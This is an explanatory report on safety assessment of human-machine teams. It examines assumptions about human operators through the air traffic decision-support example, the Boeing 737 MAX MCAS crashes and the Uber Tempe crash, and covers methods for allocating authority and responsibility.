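# Safety assessment of human-machine teams: examining the human's role as closely as the machine

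## Human-machine teams and how their safety is assessed

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Examples include a flight crew and its autopilot, or a radiologist and the software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Assessing a team's safety means finding out how it could cause harm, judging how serious that harm would be, and showing that the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

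A safeguard that relies on a person needs evidence that it works, as any other safeguard does. Engineers have long tested machine parts such as pressure valves instead of relying on the designer's promise, but they often examine the operator's role less closely. An analyst may write that the operator will notice a fault and take over, and then treat the fault as less of a concern. If the operator does not notice it, the protection is missing, just as it would be if a valve had stuck.

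### Team or tool

Researchers do not count every machine that a person uses as a teammate. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from NASA about electric aircraft that take off vertically, first requires interdependence, meaning that people and machines work in tandem and each either does better with the other or cannot do the work alone. The paper also requires a machine teammate to fill its role with some independence, which means that it can observe and analyse its surroundings, make decisions in pursuit of a goal and learn from the results. It describes this level of autonomy as beyond current systems, citing a 2021 report by the US National Academies, which predates the present generation of AI agents.

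Researchers use the word "team" far more loosely than that. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments on "human-AI teams" by how the members depend on one another, whether they could swap roles, who leads and how they communicate. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, one AI makes a recommendation and one person decides. In one of these, a guard compares a visitor's face with a record and, after advice from an AI, admits or refuses the visitor. The person could do the whole job alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how such an AI is more than a tool. In another group, a person and an AI play a video game side by side in the same role, passing a ball back and forth. If the AI had to be more than a tool and each side had to bring abilities the other lacks, 25 of the 54 experiments (46%) would no longer count as teams. This percentage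 is rough, because the sample includes only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and one author did the coding.

According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks that calling machines "teammates" is inaccurate and leads to bad design, because it suggests shared goals and agency and so blurs who is responsible. He would replace the word with "supertool", which implies that the person stays in control. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) argues the opposite, that AI agents have become team members and that people who still treat them as static tools underuse them, sometimes with bad results.

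Shneiderman surely has the better argument on responsibility, since a machine cannot lose its licence or answer to a court. But calling the machine a "tool" suggests that the person controls the outcome, and a safety assessment has to establish whether that is true. If the result can change when either the person or the machine fails, the analysis has to include both, so the wide definition at the head of this section is more useful for safety assessment. Under that definition, "team" does not imply that the machine has intentions or duties. The choice of definition can affect the analysis because, as Hughes and Habli point out, a safety analysis begins by fixing the scope of what it examines, and an analyst who classes the AI as a tool may well leave its user out of that scope.

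### Autonomy and the supervisor's position

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. In conventional automation, a programmer specifies exactly what the machine does, so the same inputs always produce the same action. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine selects and carries out actions without a person's approval or intervention. It depends on the working arrangement as much as on the machine. An automatic fire door has considerable autonomy even though it has no intelligence. A neural network that has learnt from years of air traffic has hardly any autonomy if a controller must speak every instruction to the pilots. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow how a system that learns in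 this way reached its advice unless its designers add some means of explanation.

A person who oversees a machine may have to approve each action before it takes effect. Engineers often call this having a human "in the loop". CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant* describes a European research project that is building an AI assistant that works this way for the controllers who guide aircraft towards busy airports. The AI proposes landing sequences and recommends actions, and the controller decides. In the project's workshops, controllers said decision support was the highest level of teaming they would want in their present roles.

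Alternatively, the machine acts and the person supervises, with the power to stop it ("on the loop"). The EUROCONTROL paper describes an assistant for remote control towers that takes over repetitive tasks. It can carry out certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, and the controller steps in when something abnormal happens, such as an aircraft failing to leave the runway. Finally, the machine may operate without human involvement ("out of the loop"). People still design, test and maintain such a system and decide when to switch it on, but nobody can correct a bad decision while the machine is carrying it out. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses six finer categories, ranging from machine-learning support to an AI that runs everything and allows no human intervention.

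Approving and supervising differ in practice when the person does nothing. A distracted controller delays the recommended action if the machine needs approval, but lets it proceed if the machine can act unless vetoed. Requiring approval is not always safer, because aircraft keep moving while the controller decides. If nobody approves a landing sequence in time, they continue converging on the same runway.

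### An assessment in five steps

An ordinary safety assessment describes the system, finds the hazards, rates their severity, sets requirements and gathers evidence. Organisations divide these steps differently, but the substance is much the same. For air traffic control in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *SMS Good Practice Submission* (2023) lists the steps as describe, identify, analyse, assess and treat. An AI that recommends a landing order to an approach controller is an example of a system that could be assessed this way. The landing order matters because a heavy aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, so a light aircraft needs a larger gap when it follows a heavy one than when it leads.

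The description of the machine has to state its inputs, outputs and operating conditions. In the European project, the software reads surveillance data and the output of the existing arrival-planning tool. For each flight it computes a path with waypoints, speeds, altitudes and target times, then compares the aircraft's actual position with that path and alerts the controller to large deviations. The description of the controller's role has to state what the controller must do with this output, what other information the controller uses and what other tasks the controller has at the same time. "The controller reviews the sequence" is too vague, because CORDIS mentions two roles, the approach controller and the sequence manager. The description should state which of them accepts the sequence, whether the other may change it, and how many aircraft and radio calls each is handling at the time.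 Neogi and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can begin to assess an aircraft without knowing its functions, which depend on whether and how its parts will team with a human.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Two aircraft on final approach with less than the required distance between them are a hazard. Most such pairs will land safely, but some may not. A bad recommendation on a screen does no harm by itself, but it can cause that hazard. The analyst therefore asks which wrong, late or missing machine outputs could bring two aircraft too close. The analyst also asks which actions or omissions by the controller could do so, such as approving a bad landing order, rejecting a good one, or changing the order when half the aircraft have already slowed down for the old one. The University of York's guidance on robots and autonomous systems,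 *Considering human/machine interactions*, makes finding hazards in the interaction a separate objective, with particular attention to when control passes between machine and person. The analyst has to examine machine outputs and human actions together, because two that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination.

Asking only how the controller might fail would be one-sided, because people also keep hazards from turning into accidents, often in situations for which nobody wrote a procedure. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by an aviation working group, which examined major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these events, and in more than 45% of the malfunction cases the crew had no checklist or defined procedure. Analysts who leave out such recoveries cannot determine what the team would lose if the machine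 took over more of the work.

Severity is how serious the harm from a hazard could be, regardless of how likely that harm is. (Risk combines the two.) To rate severity, an analyst has to ask what happens if the machine's output is wrong and, less obviously, what the rating assumes the controller will do. Suppose the AI places a light aircraft too close behind a heavy one. If the controller spots the mistake, the result is an extra radio call. If not, the light aircraft may roll out of control near the ground. The same fault can therefore be rated at either end of the scale, depending only on what the analyst assumes about the controller. The analyst may also count that assumption twice, by lowering the severity because the controller will intervene and then listing the intervention as a safeguard against the hazard.

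Severity determines how strict the requirements must be. Requirements for the machine might limit how often it proposes an order with too small a gap and specify what it must do when it loses its surveillance data. Engineers cannot specify that a controller will overlook no more than one bad sequence in a thousand, as they can specify a radar's failure rate. The requirements for the human's part therefore have to cover whatever makes good performance possible, such as the timing of alerts, the layout of the display, the number of aircraft per controller and the training. The European project requires its display to show the time by which the controller must act and to explain why the software chose a given path.

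Neogi and colleagues give three reasons why relying on a pilot to handle a failure may not be viable: the pilot may have too little time to respond, too poor a grasp of the situation, or skills that have faded too far. The same reasons apply to the controller, and simple arithmetic can illustrate the first. Suppose that the rules require three nautical miles between two arriving aircraft, that the actual gap is four miles, and that the aircraft behind is flying 30 knots faster than the one in front. It closes the spare mile in one thirtieth of an hour, or two minutes. If the display alerts the controller only when a quarter of a mile is left to spare, the controller has 30 seconds to notice the alert, choose an instruction, find a gap on the radio and hear the pilot read the instruction back. The aircraft needs part of the same 30 seconds to slow down. A requirement that "the controller shall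 resolve the conflict" would therefore do very little to ensure safety here, however skilled the controller.

Finally, the assessment needs evidence. Developers can replay months of recorded traffic through the software and count the orders that would have brought aircraft too close together, but that count leaves out the controller. To include the controller, they would have to put working controllers in a simulator with realistic traffic, mix in an occasional bad order, and measure how many the controllers catch and how much time is left when they do. The European project planned three validation exercises and had completed one by August 2025. Its finding that controllers prefer decision support helps designers understand what controllers will accept, but it doesn't measure how well they detect bad orders.

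An assessor also cannot simply borrow results from the research literature. Hughes and Habli warn that findings from one type of team are unlikely to transfer to another, and *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) notes that earlier studies relied overwhelmingly on chatbots with a single user, video game bots, or people playing the part of the AI. None of these settings closely resembles air traffic control, where a controller may be handling a dozen aircraft.

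The developer sets out the results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the landing-order tool, the argument might rest on two claims: that the software rarely proposes a bad order, and that controllers correct bad orders in time. A reviewer has as much reason to reject an untested claim about the controllers as an untested claim about the software.

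Controllers have kept aircraft apart for decades, and that record is good evidence about the job as they did it then. A controller who works out a landing order gets to know the traffic by doing so, whereas one who approves a finished order has to learn it some other way. Neogi and colleagues therefore expect new divisions of work to produce more assumptions about human responses that long experience cannot settle and that will need fresh studies. A harder problem is that some evidence is much easier to get than the rest. Experimenters can easily plant a bad landing order in a simulation, but they cannot so readily stage an emergency that nobody has thought of. People may contribute most in such emergencies, yet Neogi and colleagues find that researchers have collected little data on how people succeed in them.

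## Assumptions about human response in a hazard assessment

Aviation engineers use a functional hazard assessment to work out how reliable equipment must be. This early analysis lists how each function can fail and rates the severity of the result. According to the NASA paper *A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment*, the method relies mainly on expert judgement. Specialists fill in a table with the aircraft's functions, the ways each can fail, the relevant phases of flight, the effects that spread from the failure and anything that reduces those effects. They do this for the whole aircraft first and then for each system, and more detailed analyses build on the result.

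Neogi and colleagues explain that the industry's standard method requires analysts to describe how each failure affects the aircraft, the crew and the other people on board, and how they expect the crew to respond. If analysts are too optimistic about that response, the equipment may end up far less reliable than it needs to be.

### From a severity rating to a reliability requirement

European guidance for large aeroplanes sets a probability limit for each severity rating. The right-hand column below shows how often a failure could occur under each limit in an imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

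| Rating | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Occurrences in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | 1 in about 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in about 330 years |

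A failure rated major may therefore happen 10,000 times as often as one rated catastrophic. Suppose a failure would destroy the aircraft if the pilots did nothing, and analysts rate it major only because they expect the pilots to recover. In this fleet, 30 crews a year could then face it. Crashes would stay within the catastrophic limit only if no more than one crew in 10,000 failed to recover. This is the worst case under the rating, since the equipment may fail less often than the limit allows. Even so, a simulator session with a handful of pilots could never demonstrate such a high success rate.

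The rating also affects the design. Under the European rules, no single failure may have a catastrophic result, however unlikely the failure is. Designers can meet that rule by, for example, adding a second sensor and comparing the two readings. If the expected crew response lowers the rating to major, the rule no longer requires this.

Some reliance on pilots is unavoidable and often well founded. Airliners depend on crews who can keep control when an engine fails during take-off, and airline pilots practise this regularly in simulators. Analysts who gave crews no credit would push designers to add protective equipment, which can fail in its own ways.

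### MCAS and its "major" rating

Boeing had much weaker grounds for the response it expected from pilots of the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both foreign investigations and examined how Boeing had assessed the flight-control function involved. It reported its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

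The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings, and Boeing found that these tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

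MCAS was conventional automation, not AI, and followed a fixed rule. It activated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack measured by either of two sensors exceeded a threshold. It then moved the stabiliser, and moved it back once the reading fell below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. Engineers could therefore work out in advance that if a sensor stuck at a false high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly, however often the pilots corrected it, but they had no such rule for predicting how the pilots would respond.

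Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this hazard major in normal flight, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. It told the NTSB that pilots would readily recognise the problem from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the extra force needed on the control column, and could then return to level flight using the column alone or the trim. If the nose-down movement was continuous, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes flipping two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor and then trimming by hand.

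Four of the assumptions that Boeing used in assessing MCAS concerned the pilots, and Boeing applied them to flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an input that they did not command, and can counter it by moving the controls in the usual way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
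- Pilots carry out the emergency procedures that they learnt by heart in training.

These assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In its flight test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot acts at once to relieve high control forces, and so to treat those forces as brief. A manufacturer that follows this guidance has little reason to ask how long a pilot can keep pulling on a heavy column.

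In March 2016 Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. It reassessed the hazards with pilots in a motion simulator and left the rating unchanged.

### What the simulator tests left out

To test the pilots' response, Boeing's engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the same rate and for the same length of time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate any fault that could have triggered MCAS. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to the movement regardless of its cause.

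The cause of a stabiliser movement matters a great deal to the pilots, even though the stabiliser moves in the same way whatever starts it. On the 737 MAX, a false angle-of-attack reading not only moved the stabiliser but also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Neither the simulator tests nor the safety assessment of the stabiliser trim that the NTSB reviewed included these additional effects.

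The alerts left out of the tests made the pilots' task harder. Pilots normally respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but they had to raise it to counter MCAS. Disagreeing airspeeds have their own checklist, which takes up time the crew needs for the runaway stabiliser checklist. The stabiliser's movement also did not fit Boeing's description of a runaway very well. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but MCAS acted in bursts, and a pilot who trimmed the nose back up would seem, for a few seconds, to have solved the problem.

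The FAA's guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond appropriately, but that assumption depends partly on the manufacturer showing that its controls and warnings minimize crew errors. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. It believed other aircraft could have the same weakness because the FAA had given manufacturers no clear direction on the subject.

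The difficulty was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. In 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 crashed in the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked, and French investigators found that the succession of failure messages had kept the crew from diagnosing the problem quickly.

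### How three crews responded

Three crews dealt with unintended MCAS activation caused by a false sensor reading. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the one that crashed. The left sensor was reading about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker started during take-off and continued until landing. After the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds, and the crew trimmed against it. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the cutout switches, moved them back to normal, saw the problem return almost at once, and set them again. The crew worked through three checklists (for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser) and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

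A different crew flew the same aircraft on its next flight, with the same difference between its sensors. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the altitude and later the speed, so the crew was trying to work out which instruments to trust. They countered the first two MCAS inputs with the electric trim, then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew trimmed against it each time but did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

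The Ethiopian Airlines crew's response was closer to what Boeing had assumed. The left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off, about 59 degrees above the right. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. About three seconds later the captain began to trim against it, but only partly reversed the movement. After a second MCAS input the crew discussed the cutout switches and then used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the switches were no longer set to cutout. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the nose began to drop.

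This crew also flew after a warning had been issued. In November 2018 the FAA ordered a revision of the aircraft's flight manual. The revision described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the switches at cutout for the rest of the flight. This was the correct action, but having it in the manual did not prevent the second crash. Analysts who count a written procedure as protection still need to know whether crews can carry it out in the conditions that call for it.

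The first crew showed that recovery was possible, but this does not prove Boeing right or mean that the other two crews should have recovered, because a major rating requires nearly every crew to recover. Even the first crew did not recognise the problem immediately. According to the NTSB, the three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights cannot establish how often crews would have failed, especially since investigators learned of two of them because they crashed. They do refute the assumption that any trained crew would recognise the fault and respond at once.

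Training and experience may well have affected what these pilots did, and the NTSB acknowledges both as factors in such responses. But a manufacturer has to design for the range of pilots who will actually fly the aircraft. The NTSB cites general agreement among experts that a design should limit the consequences of human error.

### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to revisit every assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded control input, and to account for all the alerts that might accompany that input. It also called for validated methods to test such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most.

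How quickly pilots respond was a closely related question. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), relays the findings of an international panel of regulators on this point. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow about one second to recognise a malfunction and one to three more to react. Manufacturers appeared to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. But a test pilot knows exactly which malfunction is coming, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none. The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. It did find a NASA study in which practising airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Besides, the guidance asked manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than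 one second, so they could use the standard figure without any evidence. (Later sections deal with how to calculate response times.)

#### The US statute

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. One of its provisions (49 U.S.C. 44743, *Pilot training requirements*) prohibits the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has shown that it allowed for realistic pilot response times in abnormal conditions. The manufacturer must base its assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and take account of what human factors experts generally accept. The provision covers aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats and their cargo versions.

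This prohibition takes effect only once the FAA issues regulations under another part of the Act. That part required an expert review of assumptions about pilots, and then required the FAA to issue any regulations it considered necessary to carry out the review's recommendations. The government's April 2026 text of section 44743 still contains the condition and gives no date on which it was met. It is unclear whether the FAA has issued the regulations, so it may be wrong to cite the prohibition as a duty already in force. If the FAA decided that no new regulations were necessary, the prohibition might never take effect.

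Congress avoided this uncertainty in the next section of the U.S. Code, which deals with cockpit alerts. Since 27 December 2022, the FAA may not certify a new type of large aeroplane unless its alerting system distinguishes between warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide which corrective action to take first. Designs are exempt if their makers applied for certification before 27 December 2020. This provision addresses the kind of confusing alerts that the three MAX crews faced, but it does not require the manufacturer to show how long a crew takes to sort them out.

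#### EASA's method

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a method for checking manufacturers' assumptions about crews. According to FlightGlobal, the agency found that most manufacturers seeking certification did nothing systematic to show that these assumptions were valid. The proposal focused on cases where an expected crew action lowers the severity rating. Manufacturers would break the response down into recognition, interpretation and action, consider what new hazards a crew error might add, and keep traceable evidence. Assumptions held with more confidence would receive less scrutiny, so a well-practised response would need less new evidence than an unfamiliar one.

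The method has moved beyond the proposal stage. EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) lists the second issue of a memorandum titled "Flight Crew Human Factors Assumptions in Aircraft and System Safety Assessments", published on 10 May 2023. In August 2024, EASA added guidance on analysing reports from aircraft in service when human actions have contributed to an unsafe condition. Such reports can reveal a mistaken assumption after certification, but by then passengers are already exposed to the hazard.

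#### Industry standards

The regulators also asked two committees of SAE, an engineering standards body, to bring human factors into the industry's assessment methods. In 2025, Neogi and colleagues wrote that manufacturers were still analysing crew responses through their own processes. The industry had no established document on how to validate an expected response or how much justification it needed.

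SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been working on a standard called *Human Considerations for Functional Hazard Assessments*. EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2*, the responsible group's web page, gave a target publication date of 30 June 2026 but still listed the document as a draft in July. It is unclear whether EUROCAE has published it since, so in late 2026, more than seven years after the second crash, manufacturers cannot count on having an agreed standard.

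GAMA's 15 recommendations include developing industry-wide ways to record and validate assumptions about crews, demonstrate realistic response times, and feed experience from aircraft in service back into hazard assessments. GAMA also recommends that manufacturers check how crews respond to a system both on its own and in combination with the rest of the cockpit, including parts that a new design leaves unchanged. This advice fits the MAX well, because MCAS was a new function in an existing aircraft family and some of the alerts that accompanied its failure came from other systems. Another recommendation is to use pilots who represent those who will fly the aircraft, a subject for the later section on testing.

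The international panel wanted the FAA to develop the methods. GAMA replied that the industry should develop them, because the FAA approves a manufacturer's data, not its analytical technique. Manufacturers know their cockpits best, and GAMA is right that human factors teams cannot test every possible failure. But manufacturers also have a financial interest in lower severity ratings, since a lower rating means cheaper equipment. If they write the methods, the regulator needs the expertise to recognise an assumption with little evidence behind it and the willingness to reject it.

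### A test for any assumed response

Before lowering a severity rating because a person is expected to respond, an analyst should look for evidence that the person can notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time. The person has to manage all four. A pilot who sees the trim wheel turning but takes it for normal trimming has noticed the movement without understanding it. One who understands it and chooses the right procedure may still be unable to hold the column long enough to finish.

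To find out whether people notice and understand a fault, experimenters need to introduce the original fault with every alert it produces, not just its final effect. Participants should not know which fault is coming. To assess the decision, the analyst has to examine which procedures compete for attention and whether the person has the authority to choose between them. To assess the action, the analyst has to add up the time for all four steps, compare the total with the time before the harm becomes unavoidable, and check that the controls still work as the procedure assumes. The evidence can come from operational experience if people have met the same problem under similar conditions, as with engine failures. Otherwise it has to come from new trials, because a manual only establishes what the person is supposed to do.

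Analysts can also show how much they rely on the person. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) offers manufacturers an optional method for studying pilots' mistakes. The analyst first rates the severity of an error with no mitigation, then lists the mitigations and rates it again. The same two ratings would be useful for equipment failures. If a failure is catastrophic without the crew's response and major with it, a reviewer can see how much depends on the crew and ask for correspondingly strong evidence. If that evidence is missing, the analyst should keep the more severe rating and the designers should make the equipment meet it.

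## Allocating authority and responsibility

Boeing let MCAS move the stabiliser and relied on pilots to correct it, which left the crew responsible for the aircraft's flight path. Many human-machine teams divide authority and responsibility in this way. To judge whether such a division is safe, an analyst needs to know who may act, who must ensure that the outcome is acceptable, and what information each has. A job title such as "supervisor" does not specify these things, so the analyst has to write the roles down in a form that other people can check for gaps.

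### Four senses of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which can easily cause confusion in such a description. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, a paper from the University of York, distinguish four, following a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The safety driver of a self-driving test car has to watch the road and brake if the car does not.
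- Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened, whether or not anyone is at fault.
- Legal responsibility means being liable to pay compensation, obey a court order or face punishment.
- Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame.

An employer can be legally liable for harm an employee caused, even if the employer did not contribute to it. A person can also cause harm without deserving blame. Ryan and colleagues divide moral responsibility into accountability, where the wider community holds an actor to account, and attributability, where the actor brought about the outcome voluntarily. A safety assessment deals mainly with role responsibility, because designers can change roles before anyone is hurt.

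Ryan and colleagues record each responsibility as "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)", a form taken from their group's earlier work. The actor is a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The analyst also states the type of responsibility, as in "the safety driver (A) is role-responsible for braking when the car does not (O)". A machine can have a role and cause harm, but Ryan and colleagues do not assign it legal or moral responsibility because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent.

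This simple form exposes vague statements. "Driver attention will be monitored" doesn't specify who or what will monitor it, and "the operator is responsible for safety" doesn't specify which occurrences the operator is responsible for.

### The York method

The York method combines many such statements into a diagram. The analyst first lists the people, institutions and AI systems involved in operation, what each does, and the resources they use. A resource is something that one actor produces or maintains and another may rely on, such as a collision warning or training data. The analyst then works back to the developers, suppliers and regulators whose work affects the operation. Arrows show who is responsible for each occurrence, who uses each resource, and which actors are subordinate to others or act in their place.

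Poor performance in one role can make another role harder. In an example from Ryan and colleagues, an AI system watches for pedestrians and warns a safety driver, who then intervenes. If the warning comes late, the driver may also intervene late, even if they react at normal speed.

A team of experts then reviews each occurrence with guide words, prompts borrowed from industrial hazard studies. Baxter and Sommerville had already applied such prompts to responsibilities, with a list that included "unassigned", "duplicated" and "not communicated". Lock and colleagues had done the same with "early", "late" and "never". Ryan and colleagues adapted these into seven guide words, and the right-hand column below shows them applied to a safety driver.

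| Guide word | Example of a question to ask |
|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | Does the driver watch the road only some of the time? |
| Misassigned | Can one person stay alert through hours of uneventful driving? |
| Overloaded | Does the driver have other work to do at the same time? |
| Duplicated or conflicting | Could the driver and the car steer in different directions? |
| Missing | Does anyone check that the driver is paying attention? |
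| Early, late or out of order | Does the warning leave enough time to brake? |
| Incorrect | Could the driver take over and then do the wrong thing? |

If a task is missing, the team adds it and assigns it to someone. If two actors have the same task, the team decides which of them should do it. None of the seven prompts directly replaces "not communicated", which is worth keeping because people can be formally assigned a role without knowing it.

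The method is fairly new. Ryan and colleagues have relied largely on expert and peer review to validate it, and they acknowledge that they still need to show it finds and helps fix real safety problems.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ryan and colleagues applied their method to this crash, and one of their main sources was the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the NTSB, the road was dry and had street lighting. The automated driving system was controlling the car, and one operator sat in the driver's seat.

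Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct the sequence of events from the NTSB's report. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and the driver's only job was to watch, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber had not programmed it to recognise a person crossing away from a crosswalk, so it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Ryan and colleagues explain that each change of category erased the record of her path, so the system could not predict where she was going.

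The system first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. Fortune (2019) reported that the driver was watching a video on a mobile device. It also reported that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months earlier, and that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

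Ryan and colleagues drew two diagrams. The first shows the roles before the crash. The driving system had to warn of collisions, and the driver had to watch for them and intervene. Uber had to assess the risks, monitor its drivers' attentiveness and maintain a good safety culture. In the second diagram, guide words mark what went wrong, such as a "late" warning and "insufficient" monitoring, and many of the arrows now show causal, moral or legal responsibility. The researchers also list the findings about each actor:

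| Finding | Actor | Contributed to the crash? | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention to the road | Safety driver | Yes | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of driver attention | Uber | Yes | Untested in court |
| Poor analysis of risks | Uber | Yes | Untested in court |
| Deactivated automatic braking | Uber | Yes | Untested in court |
| Weak safety culture | Uber | Yes | Untested in court |
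| Weak state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Yes | None |
| Illegal crossing | Pedestrian | Yes | None |
| Emergency response | Emergency services | No | None |

Seven of these findings concern factors that contributed to the crash, and four of the seven are about Uber, but only the driver's inattention led to a conviction. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Chiodo and colleagues write that civil liability also fell on the driver, but according to Ryan and colleagues, Uber settled the civil case with the victim's family without admitting liability. As a result, no court ruled on Uber's part in the crash.

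The diagram links the driver's failure to earlier failures. Uber's poor risk analysis affected the driving system's performance, which led to the late warning and left the driver with less protection against a lapse of attention. However, the researchers already knew how the accident had happened. An analyst using the method in 2017 would have had to anticipate the late warning without that knowledge.

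Some of the moral labels are also open to dispute. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, because staff were under so much pressure to deliver that the failure may not have been voluntary. But a company that creates such pressure may well deserve blame for its effects. The researchers admit that such judgements may be highly subjective. An analyst can leave them out and still use the diagram to find missing or overloaded roles.

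### Mismatches and the monitoring they require

In an authority-responsibility mismatch, one agent carries out a task and another answers for the result. The driving system in Tempe had the authority to steer and brake, while the driver was responsible for avoiding a collision. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) credits David Woods with identifying the problem in 1985 and explains that the responsible agent has to obtain information about the task, monitor whoever is doing it and perhaps intervene. Handing over a task therefore creates new work that does not appear in a list of who does what.

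Aviation law makes such mismatches hard to avoid. In a talk reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026), Pritchett pointed out that a pilot can delegate authority to a machine, and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Under US rules, the pilot in command remains responsible for the flight, even when flying remotely. According to *Beyond Human Error*, from CRUSER at the US Naval Postgraduate School, military commanders also remain responsible for the results, so they will avoid even advanced systems that they do not trust.

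Ijtsma and colleagues measured the extra work in a simulation of three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with three flight crews and one air traffic controller. They divided the tasks into eight groups, such as controlling speed and handling abnormal situations, then combined five ways of allocating authority with five ways of allocating responsibility. Only five of the 25 combinations had no mismatch between authority and responsibility. In the most extreme case, the crews carried out all eight groups of tasks and the controller was responsible for all of them. The controller therefore had to monitor everything the three crews did, which a simple task list would leave out.

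The total demand on each agent, counting both tasks and monitoring, depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority. Automating a task may therefore save a supervisor less work than designers expect. The simulated agents acted instantly and never made mistakes, so the results show how much work each arrangement creates but not whether real people would manage it.

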